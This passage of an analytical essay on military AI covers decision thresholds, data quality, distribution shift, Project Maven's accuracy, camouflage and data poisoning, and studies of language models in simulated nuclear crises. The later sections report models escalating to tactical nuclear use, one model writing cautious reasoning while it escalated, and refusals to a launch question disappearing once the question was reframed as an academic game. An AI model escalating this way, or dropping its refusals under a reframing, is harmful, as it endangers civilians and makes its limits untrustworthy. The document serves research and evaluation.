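Rules can also carry old judgments into new settings. In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, a specialist recalls a contractor's engineer saying that his company had adapted the engagement logic for the Patriot air-defence system's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads, so a miss would have been catastrophic. If M is 10,000, W is 100 and there is no time for review, the rule is to fire at anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being hostile.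 That may be right against nuclear missiles, but it would be terrible in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The account doesn't make clear how much of Safeguard's weighting survived in Patriot, but anyone who reuses such software needs to check what weighting it contains.

These terms also describe Goldfarb and Lindsay's four combinations. A task is ready for automation if p is calibrated, the costs are settled and few cases fall inside the band. If p is calibrated but people can't agree even roughly on W and M, the machine can supply the probability but has no limits to apply, so a person must decide. Automation risk arises when the costs are settled but the probability is wrong, as with the false 0.98. In strategy, both the probabilities and the costs are in doubt, so the formula can't give a reliable answer.

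### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires error rates that armies often don't have. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts Patriot's rate of friendly fire in the 2003 invasion of Iraq at 18 per cent of engagements, based on two incidents, which implies about eleven engagements in all. Even if those were a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. With W at 100 and M at 10, firing is better than holding fire only if fewer than about 9 per cent of shots are wrong, so the record of a whole campaign isn't enough to tell whether Patriot's error rate was below that threshold.

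Automation can make this ignorance permanent. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, only an expert's review can show whether an answer was right, so nobody checks the answers that the system does not send for review. After a few lucky early results, the system may stop sending cases to experts, and so stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. The researchers tested two small language models on medical exam questions, asking each question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79 per cent of the time and the other 68 per cent. Treating agreement as a measure of accuracy led to at least 20 times the avoidable losses of their best method, which assumes the worst about any confidence level until experts have reviewed enough cases. An army could do something similar by sending a random sample of confident cases to reviewers, though this would cause some delay.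 The study assumes that its experts are always right, but an army cannot assume this about its reviewers.

Correlated errors are harder to see. A person adds little if they rely on the same faulty data as the machine. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been degraded for weeks, and that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had failed repeatedly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the sailors on watch didn't know which identification functions were working, and that the ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter. The US Navy also blamed a lack of cohesion across the carrier group. People were involved in the decision, but they had no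 reliable information to check their displays against.

In the worked example, a reviewer who repeats the machine's mistake raises the loss from 3 to 11.1. The delay adds 1.1, and firing when the true probability is 0.90 adds 10, so firing at once would have led to a smaller loss. Agreement between the reviewer and the machine can also create false confidence. If the machine gives 0.90 and an independent officer who is right nine times in ten also says "hostile", the combined probability is almost 0.99, above the limit for firing. If the officer has only looked at the same track on the same screen, the probability may still be close to 0.90. Nalisnick and colleagues found this kind of double counting in a common method for combining human and machine predictions. In their test with photographs that 145 people had labelled, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combined result.

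Finally, the formula puts every outcome on one scale. Setting W at 1,000 and M at 10 treats shooting down one airliner as equal to missing a hundred attackers, and many officers would refuse to state any such rate. They could instead forbid automatic fire near civil air routes, which amounts to making W infinite and moving the upper limit to 1. But the officer who gets the case still has to choose between risking the base and shooting down a possible airliner, perhaps in less than a minute and without an agreed rate.

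## What counts as good data, and how war degrades it

The air-defence rule gives sensible answers only if its starting probability is roughly right, and that depends on data. Engineers train a recognition system on past examples, and once in service it works from live sensor feeds and stored records. Data that are good enough for one decision may be too poor for another. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite imagery for the US government, gives an example in *Sensing the Threat*. An imagery analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank. Someone planning a strike may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, which can matter for the law and for the risk of escalation.

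### Relevance, currency and coverage

Data are relevant if they bear on the question. Armies usually have the most data about their last war. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 with a possible war against China in mind. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that its first data came from places such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, because American drones were flying there. Even plentiful footage of the right place may not answer the question, since a camera can show a man beside a truck without showing whether he is a combatant. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency at the time told Defense One (2025) that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data.

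How fast data go stale depends on what they describe. A bridge will be in the same place next year, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be almost 7 kilometres away ten minutes after a satellite photographed it. A crew that didn't know its direction would then have to search about 140 square kilometres. A building doesn't move, but its use can change, as it had at the school in Minab, Iran, that a missile hit in February 2026.

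Models also go out of date. Pierson complains that US approval processes freeze a model at the version that passed, while the enemy keeps changing its vehicles and camouflage. The freeze ensures that soldiers use the version that testers examined. A model that engineers update every week is more current but less thoroughly tested.

Data have good coverage when they include the range of things the system will meet. This requires negative examples, which are pictures of things that could pass for targets but aren't. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says that Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses. The next year, in Afghanistan, they identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. Sometimes data are missing because nobody kept them. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for finding submarines, they found that the hard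 drives on the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

Live feeds also have gaps. Some of the small drone boats the US wants for the Pacific have only one camera, and Manson reports that a drop of sea spray on the lens can make the software lose a ship it was tracking. A second lens would help more with this problem than better training data.

### Labels and connections

A label records what an example shows, and training treats it as the correct answer. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven's managers first asked volunteers from the armed services to label images, but the volunteers' work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms then did the job with varying success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

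Wrong labels make tests unreliable as well as harming training. If 5 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a flawless model will score 95 per cent. Testers using that set couldn't tell whether a system met the 3 per cent limit on wrong engagements in the air-defence example. War makes such mistakes hard to correct because nobody can inspect a burnt-out vehicle behind enemy lines, so the label may rest on the same blurred image that the software used.

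The right data may also exist but be out of reach of the people who need them. According to Pierson, the US divides its military imagery among agencies and levels of secrecy, and developers often can't get the pictures they need to retrain a model. Maven's team had access to several years of old drone video in storage cupboards but couldn't make it work with current systems. The team later collected a very large set of Chinese ship images, but putting the resulting algorithms onto drones went badly, partly because the drone makers preferred their own software.

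Connections have improved since. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says about 179 data feeds go into the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project. But *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the seamless linking of any sensor to any decision-maker and any weapon "more a guiding vision than an operational reality". Linking databases also spreads their mistakes. If three systems copy the same wrong record, an officer who checks all three will find that they agree.

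### How distribution shift happens

Suppose engineers train a model to find military trucks, using 10,000 labelled drone images from a desert war. The computer repeatedly predicts the labels, measures its errors and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce them. The model comes to depend on whatever colours, textures and patterns went with the label "truck" in those images, as Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained to RFE/RL. Those may include the pale ground around a truck or the sharp shadow beside it.

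The engineers then test the model on 1,000 images they held back from the same desert. The model scores well because these images have the same pale ground and hard shadows. In a forest, where the ground is dark and the shadows are gone, its score drops sharply. The software may give no warning, because it calculates its confidence from the same cues that are no longer reliable.

Let x be an image and y its correct label. Training and testing both draw on one joint distribution, P(x, y), which describes how often each kind of image occurs with each label. In the forest, P(x) has changed because the images look different, but P(y | x) has not, since a person who knew trucks would still label each image the same way. New images from the forest will usually fix that. In the air-defence example, P(y) changed when the share of hostile aircraft fell, but each type of aircraft looked the same on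 radar as before, so engineers could correct the probabilities without new images. The problem is worse if the enemy starts moving troops in white vans that used to carry only civilians. P(y | x) has then changed, so the same picture has a different correct label and some of the old labels are now misleading.

Maven models that had a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, success rates fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms made mistakes in snow and couldn't distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

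In 2021 the US Air Force tried an experimental targeting system that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but gave its results a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

### What Maven's scores measure

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Yet *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of its early detections were wrong. The two figures may come from different tests, but both could be true of the same software. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 120 rocks and bushes as vehicles. Its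 recall, the share of the vehicles it found, is 80 per cent, but its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is only 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent. Public accounts of Maven seldom make clear whether "accuracy" means recall or precision.

The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts.

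These figures describe software that is now more than two years old, and no newer score seems to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detection as having "high accuracy". In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director cited speed as evidence of a good year, saying that the delay in processing images had improved by 80 per cent. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has also accredited two models, one of them from Maven, under formal criteria for accuracy and reliability, so internal scores presumably exist. Manson's more recent reporting is less encouraging about a war with China, which the Pentagon had in mind from the start. She says that a Maven algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want.

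Maven's developers struggled to find a human baseline for the software, and they argued that a direct comparison was unfair because software can search far more ground than an analyst can. A percentage score also leaves out speed. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the path of a drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second.

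Searching a large area multiplies false alarms, though. Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, and a person taking ten seconds to dismiss each one would need almost 28 hours.

### Camouflage, decoys and false data

Unlike snow or jungle, an enemy reacts to a better algorithm and can interfere with the data the machine receives.

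| Method | What the enemy changes | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | The appearance of a real target | The system misses it |
| Decoy | The appearance of something worthless | The army wastes a weapon |
| False signal | A radio, radar or position signal | The system gets a location or identity wrong |
| Data poisoning | The examples used in training | The model contains the error before anyone uses it |

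Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. This is his estimate and not a test result, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to understate what they can do. He thinks automatic targeting works well against large offensives, in which vehicles move without camouflage. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a person.

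In the summer of 2026 Russian crews began painting trucks with bold black-and-white stripes. The stripes make the trucks easier for people to spot, but the trucks no longer resemble the images engineers used to train the software in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. Trucks with swirls instead of stripes have already appeared. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian state initiative for military technology, said that the Ukrainians also adapt continuously.

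Which side gains depends on how often the Russians repaint and how quickly the Ukrainians retrain their model. Suppose the Russians change their paint every 30 days. If the Ukrainians need 20 days to collect images and retrain, their model is out of date two-thirds of the time. If they need three days, it is out of date a tenth of the time, and repainting achieves little. If they need more than 30 days, each new model is out of date before it is ready. An army that relies on recognition therefore has to know how long retraining takes as well as how accurate its model is.

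The paint also works less well against a drone whose operator has already picked the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes machine vision that stores an image of the target and locks onto it, even if the target moves. The software only has to match what the camera showed a moment ago, and a striped truck may be easier to follow than a plain one.

Deception can be very cheap. Russia has laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* explains this as a defence against missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images. Radio jamming doesn't affect such missiles, so the defender has to change how the target looks. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Ukrainian officials say their software can tell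 decoys from real equipment by combining shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This makes an effective decoy more expensive, since a flat painting gives off no engine heat. But the officials gave no error rate, and an enemy can build a better decoy with a heater inside.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the enemy gets false or altered examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong lesson. The danger is greatest when engineers collect material that anyone can publish. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, cites an example from Manson's book in which Maven received an alert whenever a member of the public in Ukraine posted a missile explosion online. Such posts are useful because they are fast and plentiful, but an enemy can post too. False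 posts could mislead both an officer who relies on them and a model later trained on them. The main protection is to record where each example came from and set aside some trusted data for testing, but this slows the retraining that camouflage makes urgent.

### Software that has its first real test in battle

An enemy can save its best deceptions for the start of a war, so tests beforehand won't include them. Parnas (1985) made this point in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, as part of a broader case against the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. He began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a system of springs or simple circuits, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who has tested it at a few points can trust the points between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny difference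 in input can send it down another path, so engineers can infer much less about similar cases from one successful test.

Programmers make up for this with realistic trials and repairs. Even minor changes to military aircraft software go through ground tests and then flight tests in near-battle conditions, and faults still turn up in combat. For missile defence, programmers could not run realistic trials and would not have had time to make repairs.

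Parnas didn't think engineers could solve the problem by designing the system to survive partial failures. That approach had worked only where people could predict the likely failures from experience, where failures were rare and independent, and where the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during a nuclear attack. He concluded that without field tests, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

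Parnas needed only to show that nobody could know in advance whether the system would work. That is a serious objection if a government plans to depend on a defence, even if the defence would have worked. His argument doesn't prove that untested software must fail, and nuclear powers have relied for decades on warning and command systems that nobody has tested in a nuclear war.

Learning systems avoid one of his difficulties, because their makers don't have to write rules describing an enemy warhead. The model can work out the description from examples. Before a first battle, however, there are no real examples, so the makers have to guess what to put in the training set, just as they would have had to guess what to put in the rules. Learning also doesn't restore the predictability of springs and circuits. A neural network's score may change smoothly as an image changes, but it can change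 so steeply that a few tyres placed on an aircraft make the network classify it as something else, so a correct answer on one picture is weak evidence about a slightly different one.

The bigger change is that software can be repaired faster. When Maven failed in Ukraine, American officers gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv, and pressed the software companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. Scores began to recover. The invasion started in February 2022, and by May the 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day. Parnas's objection is therefore much weaker in a war that lasts for months, provided the army can survive the first weeks with poor software. It is as strong as ever in a missile war that is over within 90 minutes. Even in a long war, each retrained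 version starts out untested in battle.

Military procurement only partly accounts for this. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-point readiness scale, where level 7 means a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because the scale doesn't explicitly account for data quality. They propose a separate check on whether the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the mission, and whether anyone can retrain the model as the enemy adapts. This check would have flagged the desert footage before Maven went to the Philippines, but it wouldn't reveal a deception that the enemy has kept secret.

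### The data a long war produces

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives the rarity of war as one reason it is so hard to predict. But within a long war, the same models of truck, gun and drone may appear thousands of times. Such a war can improve the data for recognising equipment but still leave leaders with almost no data for deciding when to negotiate.

Ukraine has organised itself to use this material. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian developers favour small models that run on cheap chips and that engineers can quickly retrain. Companies collect images from their own battlefield operations and from social media. The military authorities can also select relevant parts of the defence ministry's much larger dataset and let companies train on them inside a protected military environment, without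 handing over the files. This arrangement improves relevance, currency and connection. CSIS reports that the resulting software can lock onto targets up to 2 kilometres away.

Peacetime collection can help too. In 2023 the United States began an effort to photograph Chinese vessels. It gathered hundreds of thousands of inputs from infrared sensors and from cameras on boats, on buoys and in ports. One defence official told Manson that the US was watching China's military "all the time" to get training data. These images show what the ships look like, but they can't show how the ships will behave in a war or what their crews will hang over the side once American drones are hunting them.

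Pierson goes further and argues that computer vision is already mature and that the remaining obstacles are mostly institutional. Newer models that learn from broad collections of images need fewer hand-labelled examples for each task. Pierson argues that much of the problem would go away if agencies shared their imagery, bought more from commercial satellites and approved continuous retraining rather than single versions of a model. This is persuasive about stale models, poor labels and locked databases, which a determined government could fix. It is less persuasive about camouflage, because the Ukrainians have strong reasons to retrain quickly, yet Matviyuk's drones still miss more than half their targets.

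A battlefield archive also leaves out what drone crews fail to notice, and more footage won't fill that gap. Suppose 100 trucks use a road, 60 of them plain and 40 camouflaged, and drone crews notice 54 of the plain trucks but only 4 of the camouflaged ones. Camouflaged trucks make up 40 per cent of the traffic but only 7 per cent of the trucks that anyone can label. A model trained on the archive gets very few examples of the trucks it most needs to learn, and a test on the same archive will make it look better than it is. An army can recover some of the missing examples later, for instance by capturing a position and comparing what is there with what the drones reported.

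A military can also choose tasks that don't need such good data. Change detection compares today's image of a place with earlier ones and marks the differences for an analyst, who then works out what they mean. The software needs a good record of the place but no library of enemy vehicles. Manson describes a similar idea for a war in the Pacific. American planners might declare part of the sea a combat zone, wait for civilian ships to leave, and then accept algorithms that can detect a vessel without identifying it. The approach would depend on the civilian ships having left, which the algorithms could not confirm.

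## Judgments that are hard to write down in advance

An army with perfect pictures of every truck on a road would still have to decide which trucks are worth destroying. It can write one rule for software to apply to every truck, or it can have a person judge each case.

Such a rule is easier to write when the goal stays the same while the rule is in force, and when the people with a say in it agree on what matters and how much. It also helps if few cases need different treatment from others that look the same in the records, and if results come back quickly and clearly enough to show whether the rule is bad.

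A judgment can be easy to make and still hard to write down. A soldier may see at once that a man stumbling out of a burning vehicle is trying to surrender, but a rule meant to cover every way of surrendering would run to many pages and still miss some.

### From spare parts to war aims

| Judgment | Goal | Agreement on values | Exceptions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering spare parts | Stable | Wide | Few and cheap | Within weeks |
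| Intercepting rockets | Stable during an attack | Wide while interceptors last | Some | Within minutes |
| Weighing civilian harm against military advantage | Shifts with the fighting | Partial | Many | Shows the harm, but not whether it was excessive |
| Choosing a war aim | Often changes during the war | Often poor | Every case is new | Years later, and disputed |

The truck depot's rule for ordering filters will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a unit is about to move to a desert and needs four times as many. If the rule is wrong for 2 per cent of 1,000 orders, twenty units get the wrong number of filters. Somebody complains, the depot sends another delivery and the logistics officer changes the rule. A rule for air strikes that was wrong equally often would produce twenty wrong strikes in 1,000, and those could not be undone.

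A rule for intercepting rockets can be almost as short as the rule for filters: fire at any rocket that will land in a town, and ignore those that will land in fields. Hardly anyone would dispute it, and radar soon shows whether an interceptor hit. The choice is harder when interceptors run short. If 25 rockets are heading for towns and the battery has 20 interceptors, someone must already have decided whether to protect a power station before a street of houses. Officials might argue about that for months, but they can do so before the war and give the software the resulting list of priorities.

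The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A machine can help to forecast both the harm and the advantage, but there is no agreed formula for weighing one against the other. Suppose a strike on a rocket launcher would probably kill two civilians in the house next door. Many officers would approve the strike if the launcher were about to fire on a crowded town, but few would if the crew had abandoned it with a broken axle. A rule that allowed two civilian deaths per launcher would treat both cases alike. The staff could add conditions about whether the launcher works and whether the house will be empty by evening, but they can only write conditions for cases they have thought of.

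Whether a strike was justified depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time, so its results are a poor guide. A strike that killed five civilians may have been sound on the information available. After a thousand strikes, an army can tell whether its casualty estimates were accurate, but not whether the military gains justified the deaths. Armies therefore write down only part of the judgment, such as the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve a strike. That officer must still judge whether the expected military gain justifies the deaths.

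War aims are even harder to write down in advance. A government might say it is fighting to secure its border, but one minister means a ceasefire, another means a strip of occupied land, and an ally means a return to the old frontier. After a successful first week, the second minister might want a wider strip. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that strained alliances and bad relations between politicians and officers make a shared judgment even harder to reach. The vagueness may also be useful, since the coalition might break up if its members had to write down exactly what they were fighting for. But software that ranks targets by their contribution to the war aim requires a precise statement of that aim.

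### When a good record doesn't help

People usually trust a machine because it has been right before. Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, argues that this is a weak reason when the machine's output can't be checked. Engineers typically look at whether a model passes its tests, copes with varied conditions, has performed well in use, and rests on assumptions that experts accept. This works for software that labels a vehicle as a tank, because an analyst can look at the image, but nobody can look up whether a plan will succeed. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

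Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer, and more data often helps to find it. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, involves deception and changes of mind. More data may not solve it, and the staff may never know whether they found the answer.

The argument is weaker for a long series of estimates, because officers can check their calibration. If a system puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent on 100 occasions and only 40 attacks follow, it is overconfident. But few armies will collect 100 comparable estimates before the enemy changes its habits. An army carries out only one of the plans it considers and never learns how the others would have gone. It can still check parts of a plan beforehand, such as distances and fuel. Pfaff warns that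 a language model without mapping and calculating tools will guess how fast units can move, but staff can catch this mistake before anyone sets off.

Pfaff would assess the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the situation it has to deal with. He proposes three measures:

- **Representational fit** is how accurately and clearly the system presents the situation, including its own uncertainty.
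- **Inferential fit** is how well its explanations account for the evidence, agree with what is already known and help a commander to act.
- **Output and adaptability fit** is how good the resulting decisions are, and how well people and software revise their views afterwards.

In Pfaff's opening example, sensors find armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Good representation would make the odd spacing visible. The soldiers suspect either a feint or a screen for something valuable nearby, such as air defences, and they look for radio signals and supply traffic that would support one explanation or the other. If the expected evidence never appears, a system that adapts well will lower its estimate of how likely the first explanation is instead of repeating it.

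Pfaff's criteria are sensible, but he sets no pass marks for them. People have to score plausibility themselves, and whether an explanation is good enough to act on depends on how much risk the commander will accept. A judgment scores higher on coherence, one component of inferential fit, when it agrees with existing doctrine. Yet Pfaff's own example of an unconventional judgment that succeeded is Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War, in which Grant went against accepted principles by leaving his supply lines behind. A staff scoring that plan for coherence would have marked it down. Pfaff also accepts that a decision can't be fully assessed until someone has carried it out. His last measure therefore returns to past results, but those of the whole team instead of the model alone.

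### The case that machines can judge

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. Programmers then generally had to spell out a goal before a machine could pursue it. Language models have loosened that requirement. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* gives the example of a commander who thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the software, in ordinary words, to work out which. An AI agent, meaning a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools, could search the camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothes, even though nobody had programmed it to look for hostages. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

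Automation therefore no longer depends on writing a rule for every case. An officer can write a principle such as "spare the water supply unless troops are in immediate danger", and a model can apply it to a pumping station that nobody listed. To do so, the model must interpret "immediate" and weigh the town's water against the soldiers' lives. It does this by predicting words, but this is still judgment in the economists' sense, so "AI is only prediction" is out of date as a description of what machines can do.

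Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue against relying on a model's answers for such judgments. They say that models learn what is statistically plausible, which can differ from what is true, and so make mistakes that look absurd to people. In one of their examples, a model read that a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", refused to operate on his son. When asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that she was his mother, which is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the web. In war, a case may likewise resemble many earlier ones but differ in the one detail that matters. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr want people to stay actively involved, partly to preserve the human capacity for mercy.

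A wrong answer to one riddle is weak evidence about what current models can do, and people also miss decisive details in familiar stories. Accumulated error is a more serious concern for agents. If errors are independent, an inspection system that is right about 95 per cent of images will make at least one mistake on 78.5 per cent of items that need 30 images each. An agent that makes 30 small decisions before making a recommendation has the same problem, unless its later steps catch the earlier mistakes.

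### Language models in simulated crises

Real crises are too rare to test models on, so researchers simulate crises instead. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which eight copies of a model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral situation. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden, and most escalated even from the neutral start. The countries tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023, and one lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

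*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's moves. The models also failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences.

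Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against each other in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

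Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time in response to nuclear threats and strikes. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more violent one.

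GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, an army that tested this model only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Sound written reasoning did not reliably prevent escalation. In one game Claude wrote, "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn escalated to a strategic nuclear threat.

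The design probably pushed the models towards force. Every game had a winner, and the instructions gave one of the leaders a reputation for taking risks, so a model that escalated may have been playing its assigned role well. Payne had no human players to compare the models with. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but they are not a close comparison because they weren't trying to win a game.

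*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military. They asked eight models to advise a government in 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

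Repetition accounts for some of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in a little over a quarter of such games, still far below 64 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from the different models, opponents who retaliate, the leaders' assigned personalities and the goal of winning. A model's answer to a single question is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a long crisis.

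A model's answer to a question is a poor guide to how it will answer the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its answers. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which suggests that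 models can apply a written principle to a new case without a reminder. The follow-up also let models reject all the listed options. They did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation, which the original multiple-choice format had ruled out.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same choice, changing only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A commander cannot rely on limits that disappear when the wording changes.

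These results are good grounds for keeping such models away from decisions about escalation, but they are weaker evidence that people judge better. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human players the same task, and nobody knows how often five experts would agree with each other, or how often one expert would give the same answer on five different days.

### Quality, verification and authority

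The dispute over machine judgment mixes three questions: whether a machine can make a good judgment, whether anyone can verify that the judgment is good, and whether the machine has the authority to make it. The answers can differ for a single decision. Suppose a model assesses whether the strike on the launcher is proportionate, and ten experienced military lawyers read the assessment without knowing who wrote it. If they rate it as highly as their colleagues' work, that is evidence that the machine can judge well, however it reached its answer.

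Verification is harder. The lawyers can check the facts, look for gaps in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes when only an irrelevant detail does. But if six of them approve the strike and four object, they have no agreed answer to check against. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers a partial check by measuring how often language models in a simulated conflict attacked civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses, and how many civilian casualties they would accept. These figures can be used to compare how much harm different models tolerate, but not to determine how much is acceptable. The study concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A procurement office could therefore make a judgment about civilian lives for a whole army without anyone writing it down.

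Better judgment doesn't give someone the authority to decide. A staff officer may have better judgment than the defence minister but still has no right to start a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and they would still be bound by that commitment if a machine outscored every general. Voters also give authority to ministers whose judgment in war nobody has tested.

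In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic worries that agents will acquire authority in practice without anyone granting it. If an agent decides which sensors to use, when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person, it has settled much of the question of whether to strike before an officer sees a target. Davidovic argues that, at a minimum, a human judgment should be among the main things people would cite to explain why the strike happened. An officer's signature can meet a formal requirement for human approval without meeting this condition.

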